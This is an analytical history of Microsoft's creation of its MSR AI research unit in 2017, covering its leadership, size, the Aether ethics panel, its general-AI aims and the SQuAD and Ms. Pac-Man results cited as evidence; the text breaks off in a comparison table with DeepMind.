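# The founding of Microsoft Research AI in 2017

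## How was Microsoft's AI research organised before July 2017?

Microsoft Research AI (MSR AI) was a unit of about 100 researchers that Microsoft announced on 12 July 2017. Its stated aim was to reunite branches of artificial intelligence (AI) research that had become separate, and to work toward more general AI, systems that can handle many kinds of task.

Darrow (2017), in *Microsoft Debuts AI Unit to Take on Tricky Questions*, described Microsoft Research AI as part of a broader AI and research organisation. Microsoft had formed that organisation, the AI and Research Group, less than ten months earlier by putting its much older research laboratories under the same executive as its search engine and digital assistant.

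### Microsoft Research

Rick Rashid, Bill Gates and Nathan Myhrvold founded Microsoft Research in Redmond, Washington, in 1991. It later opened laboratories in Cambridge, England, in 1997, Beijing in 1998 and New York in 2012, among other places. Microsoft Research worked on AI from the beginning. Harry Shum, who was in charge of the laboratories by 2016, wrote in a blog post for Microsoft (2016) that some of the earliest work dealt with speech, natural language and computer vision.

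Those three fields match an ambition that Eric Horvitz, the head of MSR AI, attributes to Gates. Microsoft's goal at the time was to put a personal computer on every desk and in every home. According to Weinberger's Business Insider article *Microsoft is forming a grand army of experts*, which draws on an interview with Horvitz, Gates also wanted those computers to see, hear and talk to their users. That ambition attracted Horvitz to the company in 1993, when he had just finished his doctorate. Horvitz was looking back over 24 years while promoting his new unit, so he may have made the history a little neater than it was. But GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, gave much the same account of Gates's goal in September 2017, and the early research topics fit it.

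In some ways Microsoft Research worked like a university. Its scientists published their results and collaborated with academics, which Shum called "true academic-style open research" in a 2014 open letter. He was responding to computer scientists outside the company who had raised concerns after Microsoft closed its Silicon Valley laboratory during a round of 18,000 job cuts. Shum wrote that the remaining laboratories still had more than 1,000 people, which made Microsoft Research one of the largest institutions of its kind, and that the company's commitment to fundamental research was at a historically high level. He also wrote that every organisation within Microsoft, including research, had to take part in the cuts.

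It is harder to say how much this research contributed to Microsoft's products. In a September 2016 press release, Microsoft (2016) credited the laboratories with technology in nearly every product it had made over 25 years, including Office, Xbox and Windows, but this is a broad claim by the company about itself. Clark (2017) wrote in *Import AI*, a newsletter on AI research, that Microsoft had a huge research organisation that published many interesting AI papers, but that it was "somewhat diffuse" and had no great momentum in any one direction. This was the impression of someone who worked at OpenAI, a competing laboratory.

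### The reorganisation of September 2016

On 29 September 2016 Microsoft announced the AI and Research Group, with Shum at its head. Microsoft Research went into it whole. So did three sets of engineering teams, which kept their own leaders:

- Information Platform, under David Ku
- Cortana and Bing, the digital assistant and the search engine, under Derrick Connell
- Ambient Computing and Robotics, under Vijay Mital

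The group also took in New Experiences and Technologies (NExT), an arm of Microsoft's research effort that incubated new technology. GeekWire described the combined group as the company's fourth engineering division, alongside Office, Windows, and Cloud and Enterprise. The research organisation's scientists now belonged to a division that also ran products.

The departure of a senior executive, Qi Lu, also played a part. Lu, who was stepping down because of health problems, had run the Applications and Services Engineering group, which included Bing, Cortana, Office and Skype. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Forms Massive AI Research Group*, relying on a ZDNet report about an internal email from the chief executive, Satya Nadella, reported that Nadella gave Bing and Cortana to Shum, and Office and Skype to another executive, Rajesh Jha. The press release doesn't mention Lu. His departure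 may have settled the timing of the merger, or even which products Shum received, but the reason Nadella gave in his email was strategic. He expected AI to spread through all of Microsoft's platforms and wanted the new group to speed that up. In the same week, Microsoft became a founding member of the Partnership on AI, a consortium of technology companies, with IBM, Facebook, Amazon and Google.

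Shum had worked in both research and product development, which the reorganisation was meant to bring closer together. He took a doctorate in robotics at Carnegie Mellon University in 1996 under the AI researcher Raj Reddy, according to HKUST's biography, *Prof. Harry Heung-Yeung SHUM*. His field was computer vision and computer graphics. Microsoft's biography page, *Harry Shum*, covers the rest of his career. He joined Microsoft Research in Redmond in 1996 and moved to Beijing two years later as a founding member of the laboratory there, which he eventually directed. From 2007 to 2013 he was responsible for developing Bing. He then returned to research as executive vice president for technology and research, the title he used when he signed the 2014 letter. He led the AI and Research Group until early 2020.

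The group's task was to carry out a strategy of making AI available to any person or company, which Microsoft called "democratizing AI". The strategy had four areas.

| Area | What Microsoft planned |
|---|---|
| Agents | Change how people deal with computers, through assistants such as Cortana |
| Applications | Build AI into every program, from a phone's photo app to Skype and Office 365 |
| Services | Offer the same abilities, such as vision and speech, to outside developers for use in their own software |
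| Infrastructure | Build a very powerful AI supercomputer on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing platform, and let anyone use it |

The four are places where AI would reach customers, not research goals, and some were already widely used. Cortana had 113 million users at the time, by Shum's count, and had answered over 12 billion questions. The strategy does not mention general AI, which became a public aim only with MSR AI.

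### Why Shum wanted research next to products

In the blog post of the same day, Shum explained why. He argued that isolated laboratories could not deliver "end-to-end innovation" in AI by themselves, and that it would take a combination of advances in algorithms and systems with products running at large scale. His examples were all of research contributing to products. He wrote that Bing had long benefited from partnerships between researchers and engineers, and that Skype Translator, the chatbot XiaoIce and Cortana would have been impossible without years of investment in machine learning, speech recognition and language processing.

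These examples support the case for funding research more strongly than the case for a merger, since they all predate the merger. A merger could plausibly add speed, and GeekWire found one case of this a year later. A researcher had devised a new method for recognising human emotion, and Microsoft released it to cloud customers within weeks. People inside the group said that under the old arrangement, the release could have come months or longer after the academic paper was published. This is only one case, and it comes from people who had an interest in sharing it.

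Samir Diwan, a former Microsoft manager who ran a chatbot startup, suggested to GeekWire that research might gain more from the products than the products gained from research. Machine learning systems improve with data, and researchers who sat closer to Bing or Office could learn from what millions of people did with them. The improved methods could then go back into the products. Diwan expected the real gains to be years away. Shum acknowledged in the same article that Microsoft had to work out whether the individual or the company held the rights to the data before it could combine sources such as Office and LinkedIn, the professional network it had bought.

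Competition was another motive. Rob Sanfilippo, an analyst at the research firm Directions on Microsoft, told GeekWire that the company wanted to avoid missing another giant opportunity, as it had with mobile phones and social media. He thought the public arguably saw Amazon as the leader, because more people knew its assistant Alexa than Microsoft's Cortana.

Shum's tone changed with the new arrangement. In 2014 he had promised outside scientists that Microsoft Research would remain committed to fundamental research. In the 2016 press release he described his job as making the laboratories "even more of a value-creation engine" for Microsoft and its industry. The two statements were meant for different audiences and do not contradict each other, but a researcher who read both could reasonably expect more pressure to produce useful work.

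### How large was the group?

During the AI and Research Group's first year, Microsoft and the press put its size at more than 5,000 people in September 2016, about 7,500 in July 2017 and nearly 8,000 in September 2017.

The figure of more than 5,000 most likely includes Microsoft's researchers, though the press release is ambiguous. Its opening sentence describes Microsoft bringing together its research organisation "with more than 5,000 computer scientists and engineers" who worked on AI products. Read literally, this adds the researchers to the 5,000, and since Microsoft Research had upwards of 1,000 people, the total would have been over 6,000. But the release's subheading describes Shum as leading more than 5,000 people worldwide, and Shum wrote in a blog post the same day that the "combined group" would include more than 5,000.

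GeekWire calculated that the group had grown by 60 percent in its first year, from 5,000 people to nearly 8,000. If the 5,000 included the researchers, which is more likely, 60 percent is still slightly too high, because the group started with more than 5,000 people and ended the year with fewer than 8,000. If the researchers were in addition to the 5,000, the growth was closer to a third.

The middle figure, approximately 7,500, comes from a post that Shum wrote for Microsoft (2017) on the day he announced MSR AI. He mentioned the group's creation the previous September, but the figure has to be its size in July 2017 rather than its size at the start, because he counted Azure Machine Learning among the member teams, and that team was not on the list in 2016.

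Some of the group's growth came from people who already worked at Microsoft. The Azure Machine Learning team, under Joseph Sirosh, moved into the group from the Cloud and Enterprise division. Other people arrived through hiring and through acquisitions such as Maluuba, a deep learning startup whose adviser Yoshua Bengio, a leading researcher in the field, also became an adviser to Microsoft. GeekWire listed these sources of growth but did not report how many people came from each, so the number who were new to the company is unknown.

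The laboratories were a small part of the group on any of these counts. According to Weinberger, MSR AI took in roughly a tenth of Microsoft Research, which again implies about 1,000 people in the laboratories. That would be about 13 percent of the group's 7,500 people, with MSR AI making up little more than one percent.

### Narrow and general AI

Nearly everything Microsoft's AI teams had built by then was narrow AI, meaning systems built to do one kind of task. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, point out that it could beat him at chess, and perhaps at a few basic tasks such as multiplication, but at nothing else. Microsoft's record results of 2016, one in speech recognition and the other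 in image recognition, were narrow in the same sense.

General AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a single system that can handle a wide range of tasks. An example would be a program that could beat Kasparov at chess, discuss the game with him and help him plan his journey home. Fitzgerald and colleagues note that a system can be general without being very sophisticated, and that one as capable as a person need not think like a person. Journalists in 2017 often did not distinguish between these ideas. Weinberger, for instance, described general AI as a system that would think and reason like a human.

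Several laboratories were already pursuing general AI by mid-2017. DeepMind, in London, had done so since 2010, and Google had owned it since 2014. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit in San Francisco. Smaller ones included Vicarious in San Francisco, Nnaisense in Switzerland and GoodAI in Prague. Clark placed Facebook's laboratory between these and ordinary advanced research, and thought Amazon and Apple had focused on applied AI.

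There were also many lesser-known projects. Baum (2017), in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, counted 45 active in November 2017, most of them in universities or companies. Three years later, Fitzgerald and colleagues searched more widely and raised the 2017 count to 70. They left out projects that worked only on deep learning, the technique behind most of the recent progress, unless they explicitly said they were trying to build general AI.

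## What did Microsoft announce on 12 July 2017?

Shum announced MSR AI at an event in London, which Microsoft held partly to celebrate the 20th anniversary of its research laboratory in Cambridge, England. He spoke alongside Horvitz; Chris Bishop, director of the Cambridge laboratory; and Emma Williams, a general manager at Bing. Scientists, technology experts and journalists attended, and several customers came to show how they used Microsoft's AI tools. Nadella was in Washington that week for a conference with partners and customers, as Roe reported in *Microsoft Lays Out Its AI Ambitions* (2017).

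The new unit was one of six items in a summary of the event by Microsoft. The other five were:

- AI for Earth, a programme to give environmental researchers and charities access to AI tools
- Seeing AI, a free iPhone app that reads text aloud and identifies products and people for blind users
- a partnership with Max Welling, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam
- updates to Cognitive Services, the AI features that Microsoft offered to outside developers
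- an ethical design guide for people building AI products

In his post for Microsoft that day, Shum called MSR AI "a research and incubation hub within our research organization". He said its job was to tackle some of the hardest problems in AI and to get new AI methods into products faster. It would work closely with the other laboratories and the product groups.

### When the unit began

Microsoft announced MSR AI on 12 July, but it may not have created the unit that day. Shum wrote that the company "talked publicly for the first time" about MSR AI that day, which suggests that it already existed, and Darrow wrote that Microsoft had created it. But Microsoft's summary of the event said the company "will set up" the unit, and Bloomberg's *Microsoft Creates New AI Lab to Take on Google's DeepMind* (2017) said it was "setting up" the laboratory.

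There is better evidence from two months earlier. Quartz's *Microsoft's new head of research has spent his career building powerful AI* reported that Horvitz had been appointed the day before as head of all of Microsoft's research centres outside Asia, and listed "setting up a dedicated AI initiative within Redmond" among his new duties. Wright (2017), in *Eric Horvitz, Former CCC Council Member, is New Head of Research*, quoted the article on 2 May, so Horvitz had the job by 1 May at the latest. Quartz did not name the initiative, but the description fits MSR AI.

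By the day of the announcement, the unit had a website listing its staff and projects, so Microsoft had evidently decided who belonged to it. MSR AI was therefore most likely formed between the start of May and 12 July. Microsoft did not give an exact founding date in any of its announcements.

### Leadership and size

MSR AI was part of Microsoft Research, which was part of Shum's AI and Research Group. Horvitz headed the unit, according to Xconomy's *Microsoft Paints Picture of Helpful A.I., Deployed to Benefit Humans*, and he also ran Microsoft Research's laboratories in Redmond, Bangalore, New York, Cambridge in Massachusetts and Cambridge in England. He could therefore assign people to the new unit without negotiating with another laboratory head, at least outside Asia.

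Horvitz had trained in medicine and AI at Stanford. In a December 2017 podcast from Microsoft Research (2017), he described his doctoral work on how a computer should decide when time is short. His example was a patient gasping for breath, with two possible causes that call for different treatment. More computation might give a better answer, but the patient gets worse during the wait, so the program also has to estimate whether further computation is worth the delay. Horvitz had been president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading society for AI researchers, and had worked on the social effects of AI for about a decade.

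Accounts of the unit's size differ slightly. Five days after the London event, Horvitz (2017) put it at "about one hundred folks" in *Faculty Summit 2017 focuses on technical breakthroughs and societal influences*. Darrow also gave about 100, while Bloomberg and Roe gave more than 100. Shum's post included no figure.

The lowest figure comes from Xconomy, which found 87 people on the unit's staff page at launch. It is the only one of these figures based on a count of names. The page may have been incomplete, or the round figure of 100 may have included people who had yet to join, but "more than 100" looks a little high for July 2017.

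Whether it had 87 people or 100, the unit was roughly a tenth of Microsoft Research and a little over one percent of Shum's group.

### How much of it was new

Most of the researchers already worked at Microsoft. Horvitz told Weinberger that the unit would bring together roughly 100 of the company's AI experts so that they could do more, faster. BigDATAwire's *Microsoft Chases General AI with New Research Group* (2017) described them as working across some 15 groups, including deep learning, conversational systems and machine teaching. The unit's website listed 13 projects, among them aerial informatics, immersive rooms and language processing for biomedical texts. These subjects are quite specialised for a unit with such a general aim, which suggests that the researchers brought existing projects with them.

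Horvitz told Bloomberg that, besides regrouping, Microsoft planned to hire computer scientists and experts in fields such as cognitive psychology, the study of how people perceive, remember and reason. He also announced a partnership with the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where neuroscientists, cognitive scientists and computer scientists study intelligence together. Both the hiring and the partnership fit one of Microsoft's aims for the unit, which was to investigate the human mind and use the findings to build more flexible AI. Bloomberg did not report how many people Microsoft would hire or what the partners would do together.

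The MIT partnership may not have been entirely new either. A grant abstract for the center, in the database Grantome, lists Microsoft as an industrial partner, along with IBM, Google and DeepMind. It also lists Willow Garage, a robotics company that closed in 2014, so the abstract was probably out of date or several years old when Horvitz announced the partnership. He may have meant a closer relationship between the center and his unit.

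It is less clear where the members worked. Bloomberg, Darrow, Roe and Xconomy all placed the unit at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond. But an analyst who attended the event wrote in Constellation Research's *Event Report* (2017) that the team had "representation in all the company's labs around the world", including the one in the UK. These accounts can both be true if Redmond was the base and some members stayed at their existing labs. That would also fit Weinberger's description of the arrangement as "one figurative roof".

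Still, it is doubtful that the initiative had members in every laboratory. That claim comes from one observer, and it would have to include Beijing, which Horvitz did not control. In May, Quartz had listed two separate tasks for him, bringing AI expertise from every laboratory into Microsoft's products and setting up the initiative in Redmond. An analyst listening to a presentation could easily have confused the two. The Redmond base is well supported, and the initiative probably had some members elsewhere.

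### Aether

Microsoft also announced Aether, an internal advisory panel whose name stands for AI and ethics in engineering and research. Neither Shum's post nor Microsoft's two accounts of the event mention it. Bloomberg and Weinberger, who had both interviewed Horvitz, reported it, and so did CCS Insight's *Microsoft Showcases Its AI Leadership*, written by an analyst who was at the event.

Horvitz chaired the panel, which had representatives from every division of the company. Weinberger described them as executives and said they included lawyers. The panel was to work out best practices for researching, building and releasing AI, and to spot possible abuses before they happened.

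Accounts of Aether's authority differ. Bloomberg reported that it would provide "ethical oversight" and report directly to Nadella. Horvitz wrote in his post that it "works to advise" Nadella and the senior leadership team, and CCS Insight also called its role advisory. These descriptions are compatible, since a panel can report to the chief executive and only advise him. But "oversight" suggests a power to stop things, and nobody at Microsoft claimed that power for Aether in July 2017.

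It gained some influence later. According to Eric Horvitz's website's *Aether Committee*, a working group proposed criteria in 2017 for identifying "sensitive" uses of AI, which would need a special review before release. A use counts as sensitive if it has a significant chance of:

- seriously injuring someone, physically or psychologically
- affecting a person's legal position or opportunities, such as access to credit or a job
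- restricting human rights

Horvitz, who chaired the committee, said in an April 2018 lecture that it "has teeth" and that Microsoft had given up significant sales because of concerns about misuse, GeekWire reported. This is his own account, and he did not name the lost customers in the reported remarks. Even so, turning down those sales suggests that senior managers took the committee's advice seriously. Microsoft's later document *Our approach to responsible AI* still described the committee's role as advisory.

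Horvitz's two jobs created a possible conflict of interest. He led the unit with Microsoft's most ambitious AI research goal, and he chaired the panel that was supposed to notice when the company's AI work might cause harm. The problem was somewhat reduced because the panel could go directly to Nadella rather than through Shum, whose group included MSR AI. By 2019, however, Shum and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, were leading Aether at the executive level, according to Axios' *Microsoft out-savvies Google on AI ethics* (2019). Aether involved more than 100 employees by then.

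Aether's starting date is also uncertain. Horvitz's website and Microsoft's later document both give 2016, and the website names Smith as co-founder. But the website also calls 2017 the committee's first year, and Natasha Crampton, who leads Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, gave 2017 in an interview for Microsoft. Horvitz and Smith may have agreed on the idea in 2016 and assembled the committee in 2017.

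### The design guide and the Partnership on AI

Williams presented the ethical design guide, which drew on AI principles Nadella had published in June 2016. In her view, AI products should meet people's emotional as well as practical needs, respect society's values, understand context and change over time. They should also help people connect with colleagues and family without getting in the way. She told Weinberger that computers should talk to people "in a way that's friendly and approachable". The guide was meant to help engineers extend what people can do without making people feel obsolete.

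Much of this is advice on how a product should behave towards its user. It has less to do with the decisions Aether was set up to consider, such as whether Microsoft should sell a system to a particular customer. The guide was probably unfinished. Constellation Research wrote that Microsoft had created it, but Microsoft, in its longer account of the event, described itself as "committed to exploring" design principles and a guide. CCS Insight expected Aether to produce the guide, whereas Weinberger wrote that Williams's group was in charge of it.

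Shum cited the Partnership on AI as evidence that Microsoft did not expect to develop AI responsibly on its own. Horvitz had been its founding co-chair and was due to become sole chair in 2018. Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* reported that at the launch in September 2016 he promised a "fiercely independent" nonprofit, with people from policy, law and science on its board to balance the companies. The founding companies paid for it but did not disclose how much. Apple had joined by May 2017, and Horvitz told Quartz that about 60 more companies wanted to join.

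The partnership's main task was to develop best practices on subjects such as fairness, transparency, privacy and safety. It gave Microsoft a place to discuss standards with its competitors, but had no announced role in supervising MSR AI.

### What Microsoft left out

Shum's post and Microsoft's two accounts of the event contain no budget for MSR AI. The only sum in them is more than $2 million for AI for Earth over the next year. Companies often keep the budgets of internal units private, and since most of the staff were already on the payroll, the extra cost may have been small. MIT News' *IBM and MIT to pursue joint research in artificial intelligence* (2017) reported two months later that IBM had promised $240 million over ten years for a joint laboratory with MIT. IBM had more reason than Microsoft to name a figure because its contract was with an outside university.

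Microsoft also set no deadlines for the unit to achieve results and named no test that would show whether its systems were becoming more general, so it would be hard for anyone outside the company to judge whether MSR AI had succeeded.

Microsoft also did not announce a research programme on AI safety, the study of how to prevent AI systems, including much more capable future ones, from causing serious harm. Shum wrote that Microsoft did not want to "put the brakes on this speed of progress" but would advance responsibly. He asked for tools that were understandable and as unbiased as possible. Xconomy found that one project on the unit's website did address the dangers of "black-box" models, whose users cannot see how the models reach a decision.

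Horvitz came closest to describing a wider programme in a talk on 17 July. According to M+E Connections' *Microsoft Research Director*, he listed three aspirations for AI: more general intelligence, collaboration between people and AI, and leadership on "AI, people and society". The third could include safety, but his written account from the same day of MSR AI named only the first two as the unit's aspirations.

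He was interested in the subject himself. In February 2017 he had helped organise a workshop where about 50 computer scientists and others described their worst fears about AI. They had to spell out each step leading to the disaster, and then one team defended the scenario while another argued against it. In the December podcast he argued that making present-day systems safe and reliable in high-stakes uses would also help with far more intelligent systems later. If he was right, some of MSR AI's ordinary research could have contributed to long-term safety, but Microsoft did not give the unit that task in its announcement.

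## What did Microsoft mean by more general AI?

Microsoft wanted AI that could combine several abilities in one system and apply what it learned from one task to another. It argued that MSR AI was needed because AI had split into fields whose researchers rarely worked together, which left them poorly organised to build such systems.

### The case for reuniting the fields

Horvitz told Bloomberg that AI had undergone "a tremendous amount of centrifugal force over the years". Experts in computer vision and experts in language rarely talked to each other, though both fields made progress. In September 2017 he told GeekWire that Microsoft had built "wedges of competency", such as excellent systems for recognising speech, captioning images and recognising objects, each limited to its own task.

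Many useful tasks, however, need several abilities at once. Shum's example was a system that understands language and then acts on that understanding. An assistant that books a trip from a spoken request, for instance, has to recognise the words, work out what the speaker wants and plan the journey. If these parts are developed by separate teams that seldom talk, they may not fit together well. Microsoft therefore put people who studied perception, learning, reasoning and language into one unit with common goals.

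Bloomberg, paraphrasing Horvitz, gave the example of a single system that could plan the best route through a city, minimise a tax bill and understand sarcasm or gestures. These are very different problems:

- To plan a route, a program searches a map for the path that costs the least time or distance. Computers could already do this well.
- To reduce a tax bill, it has to apply a large set of written rules to one person's finances and compare the legal options.
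- To understand sarcasm, it has to notice that a speaker means the opposite of the words, using tone, the situation and knowledge of people.

Three separate programs behind one interface could satisfy this description, but they would still be narrow AI. A general system would be more useful because it could combine its abilities. If a driver says "Wonderful, another toll road," the system should recognise a complaint and look for a different route. It might also take into account that tolls on a work trip can affect the driver's taxes.

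In his post for Microsoft, Shum said he wanted tools that combined existing functions and also had abilities that come naturally to people, such as applying knowledge of one task to another and a commonsense understanding of the world. Closer cooperation would help researchers combine functions, but it is less obvious how it would give a machine common sense.

### How Microsoft worded the aim

Shum's post never used the term "general AI". Other accounts did, with differing levels of ambition.

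| Account | Aim |
|---|---|
| Shum, 12 July | Combine functions such as recognising faces and words, and add common sense |
| Microsoft's statement, quoted by BigDATAwire | Develop "a more general, flexible artificial intelligence" |
| Bloomberg | Work toward a single system for a wide range of tasks |
| Horvitz, 17 July | Understand "methods that could support more general artificial intelligence" |
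| Weinberger | Build general AI in the long term |
| GeekWire, September | Combine Microsoft's abilities in a quest for general machine intelligence |

Horvitz's version is the most modest, because researchers could learn a lot about methods that might support more general AI without ever building such a system. Weinberger's is the most ambitious, because a project to build general AI succeeds only once the system exists. "More general" is in between, because it is a matter of degree. A program that can read a document and answer questions about it is more general than one that only transcribes speech.

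Horvitz may have spoken more boldly to Weinberger than he wrote, but Weinberger's article does not quote him promising to build general AI. M+E Connections' report of his 17 July talk also used somewhat stronger language than his written account, describing an aspiration "to attain more general intelligence".

Horvitz's written wording is probably the best guide, because he led the unit and chose the words himself. Shum did not use the term, but that does not suggest he disagreed. According to GeekWire, he told an audience in September that computers did specific tasks very well but could not compete with a child at general tasks. Microsoft most likely meant a direction for research, with general AI as a distant possibility.

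### Machine reading

As evidence of progress, Shum cited machine reading, in which a computer answers questions about a text. He wrote that Microsoft's integrated approach was "currently leading a competition in the field", but did not name the competition.

The test was probably the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *SQuAD*, with 107,785 questions about 536 Wikipedia articles. They paid people online to read a paragraph, write up to five questions about it and highlight the answers. For example, one paragraph explains that precipitation falls under gravity, and the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". Every answer is a continuous piece of the paragraph, so a system only has to find where it starts and ends. Researchers submitted their systems to Stanford, which ran them on questions it kept secret.

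SQuAD has two scores. Exact match is the percentage of answers that are identical to one of the answers people gave. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. If the correct answer is "Panic of 1901" and a system answers "Panic", all of the system's words are correct, but it has found only a third of the words it needed. F1 is the harmonic mean of these two proportions:

F1 = 2 × (1 × 1/3) / (1 + 1/3) = 0.5

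The system therefore gets half credit on F1 and none on exact match. *Smarnet* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2017) lists the scores of leading systems as of 14 July 2017, two days after Microsoft's announcement.

| System | Developer | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-NET | Microsoft Research Asia | 77.7 | 84.7 |
| Smarnet | Zhejiang University and Eigen Technologies | 76.0 | 83.5 |
| ReasoNet | Microsoft Research, Redmond | 75.0 | 82.6 |
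| People | | 82.3 | 91.2 |

These are scores for ensembles, in which several trained copies of a system answer together. Microsoft's lead was narrower than it looks. On Stanford University's leaderboard, a single-copy system from Salesforce, dated 10 July, scored slightly higher than a single copy of R-NET. On 25 July, an ensemble from a Chinese laboratory run jointly with the company iFLYTEK beat R-NET's mid-July score.

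R-NET came from the Natural Language Computing Group at Microsoft Research Asia, in Beijing, which described it in *R-NET* (2017). The system works in four steps:

1. It converts the words of the question and the passage into lists of numbers that reflect their context.
2. It compares each word of the passage with the question and gives less weight to irrelevant parts.
3. It compares the passage with itself, so that a clue in one sentence can help it judge a possible answer in another.
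4. It chooses the first and last words of the answer.

This is impressive engineering, but SQuAD did not require much generality. Rajpurkar and colleagues examined 192 of its questions and found that only 13.6 percent required combining information from several sentences. *Business AI Tops the SQuAD Leader Board*, by a Microsoft team building customer service software, said that SQuAD needed no outside knowledge and that "matching can often work". The team's customers asked questions in longer conversations, and answering them required outside knowledge and inferences across several passages.

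Shum also presented machine reading as proof that combining disciplines works, because it needs both language processing and deep learning. R-NET draws on both, but its results did not improve when the group added grammatical information, such as parts of speech and sentence structure, or when it added a component meant to reason in several steps. These findings are poor evidence that adding expertise from a neighbouring field improves a system, though the group cautioned that they applied only to its own system and settings.

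By January 2018, a later version of R-NET had passed the human exact-match score, 82.65 percent to 82.30 percent, but it still trailed people on F1. The human score measures how often people chose the same words as each other, so two people who understood a passage equally well could lose points for highlighting slightly different phrases.

### Ms. Pac-Man

Weinberger cited a different result as evidence that Microsoft was on the right track. In June 2017, an AI from Maluuba, the Montreal company Microsoft had bought that January, achieved the maximum score of 999,990 in the Atari version of Ms. Pac-Man. *Acquired by Microsoft, Maluuba’s AI Beats Ms. Pac-Man, Eyes Sales Orgs* (Hernandez, 2017) reports that Maluuba said it chose the game because beating it requires human-like intelligence.

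The program used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from the rewards it receives. In Ms. Pac-Man the rewards are points, and the program has to estimate how many each move will eventually bring. This is hard because the pellets, ghosts and fruit can be arranged in up to 10^77 ways, far too many to learn one at a time.

van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, divided the problem among many small learners. They split the total reward R into parts, one for each object in the game:

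R = R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ

Each learner estimates the value, Q, of a move using only its own part of the reward. In the simplest version, the program adds up these estimates and chooses the move with the highest total:

Q = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ

If a pellet lies to the left with a ghost just behind it, the pellet's learner might give a left turn a value of 8, and the ghost's learner might give it −500. The total is −492, so Ms. Pac-Man goes another way. Microsoft's *Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) Achieving super-human performance on Ms. Pac-Man* reported about 160 learners for each of the game's four maps. Each learner's problem had only about a thousand possible situations, few enough for the program to store a separate value for every one.

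The team tested the program in games that always began the same way and in games that began at random points in a human player's game.

| Player | Fixed start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Reward Architecture | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier AI | 6,673 | 2,251 |

The random starts test skill better because a program cannot succeed by memorising one game. The new method scored more than ten times as high as the best earlier AI and about 55 percent higher than the human.

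The famous score of 999,990 came from a separate experiment, in which the researchers added a memory that recorded the program's moves whenever it finished a level without losing a life. When the program met that level again, it repeated those moves. This worked because the game always started the same way, a weakness in the test that the researchers said they were exploiting. They wrote that this memory "does not generalise". The perfect score was therefore weaker evidence of general ability than the much lower scores from random starts.

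Those scores were for one game, and the researchers had supplied a lot of knowledge about it, including which objects were on the screen and how many points each was worth. They also tested the method on a simple fruit-collecting task and argued that many real-world tasks could be divided in a similar way. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft AI achieves first-ever perfect score in Ms. Pac-Man game* (2017) reported a similar claim from Microsoft. If so, the method would be widely usable, but for building narrow systems. Van Seijen and colleagues contrasted their work with research on generalising across tasks and said they focused on solving a single complex task.

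Neither result shows what MSR AI could do, because both laboratories published their work before Microsoft announced the unit, and neither was in Redmond. ReasoNet had a closer connection to Redmond but was not in first place.

### General AI and products

MSR AI also had the nearer aim of improving products people already used. Horvitz told Weinberger about an internal presentation on how Excel might catch errors in formulas before users made them. He called this "augmenting human cognition", which he also named in his written account as one of the unit's two aspirations. He said he enjoyed being at the top of the charts in games and other challenges, but it was time to bring the technology to products.

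A narrow system could do much of this work in Excel. If nine cells in a column add up the numbers to their left and the tenth multiplies them, a program can flag the tenth without understanding what the spreadsheet is for. A more general system might recognise that the tenth cell correctly calculates a tax. The two aims overlap here, but a product team with a deadline would probably build the narrow system first.

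Product work can also give researchers harder problems. Most of the scientists on the customer service team came from Microsoft Research, and by September 2017 they had built FusionNet, a new system that ranked first on SQuAD. They had trained it on passages with misleading sentences added, because they wanted it to reason rather than match words. Research could help products too. TOP500, a website about supercomputing, reported that Microsoft had already put earlier versions of its SQuAD model into Bing.

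But product work also took researchers away from research. Jianfeng Gao, who led a deep learning team, recalled on a Microsoft Research podcast that the company had moved his team to Dynamics, its business software division, and asked him to build products for customers. He eventually had to choose between managing the new product team and returning to research. He chose research and set up what he thought was probably the largest research team in MSR AI.

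### Would reuniting researchers produce general methods?

Bringing researchers together can solve a communication problem. If the vision and language groups already have methods that would work well together, a shared unit could help them find out sooner. But if nobody has a good way to carry knowledge from one task to another, the researchers still have to invent one.

Ideas could also cross between fields without a reorganisation. R-NET used attention, which other researchers had published in 2014 for machine translation, and pointer networks, which their inventors had first tried on geometry problems. The group in Beijing could learn about both by reading the papers. Google, meanwhile, was trying to unite the fields within a single model. A month before Microsoft's announcement, Google researchers had published a paper on MultiModel, an architecture that spanned several subfields of AI,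 as BigDATAwire noted.

Broad ability later came mainly from large models that learned many tasks together from varied data, rather than from combining separate expert systems. Microsoft adopted this approach too, and its *Foundation of AGI* describes research on bringing such models together across tasks, languages and types of data.

The unit may still have helped. According to Microsoft Research, Gao's team later worked on networks that learned several tasks at once and on models trained on both images and language. This work was much closer to what Shum had described than R-NET or the Ms. Pac-Man program was. But Gao had already moved between speech, language processing, web search and translation during almost twenty years at Microsoft, so he might well have done this work without MSR AI.

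## How was the launch received, and which readings held up?

Journalists disagreed about what Microsoft had created. Bloomberg presented MSR AI as a rival to DeepMind, as did TechCrunch's *Microsoft creates an AI research lab to challenge Google and DeepMind*. Darrow, writing in Fortune, called the unit "roughly analogous" to DeepMind. Weinberger used plenty of military language about a war between technology companies, but he described a regrouping of experts who already worked for Microsoft.

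Both readings could be right, since Microsoft could build a rival to DeepMind by regrouping its existing staff. The regrouping is well supported, because most of the researchers and many of their projects were already at Microsoft, but the comparison with DeepMind is more doubtful.

### Was it Microsoft's DeepMind?

Bloomberg wrote that Microsoft was "entering the race" to develop more general learning systems, and named DeepMind, Google Brain, OpenAI and GoodAI as competitors. This description was Bloomberg's own, and the article quoted Horvitz on bringing researchers together but not on competing with anyone. TechCrunch took some of its details from Bloomberg, so its headline is not strong independent support. Darrow did not explain her comparison.

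The two organisations differed in several ways.

| | MSR AI | DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 2017 | 2010 |
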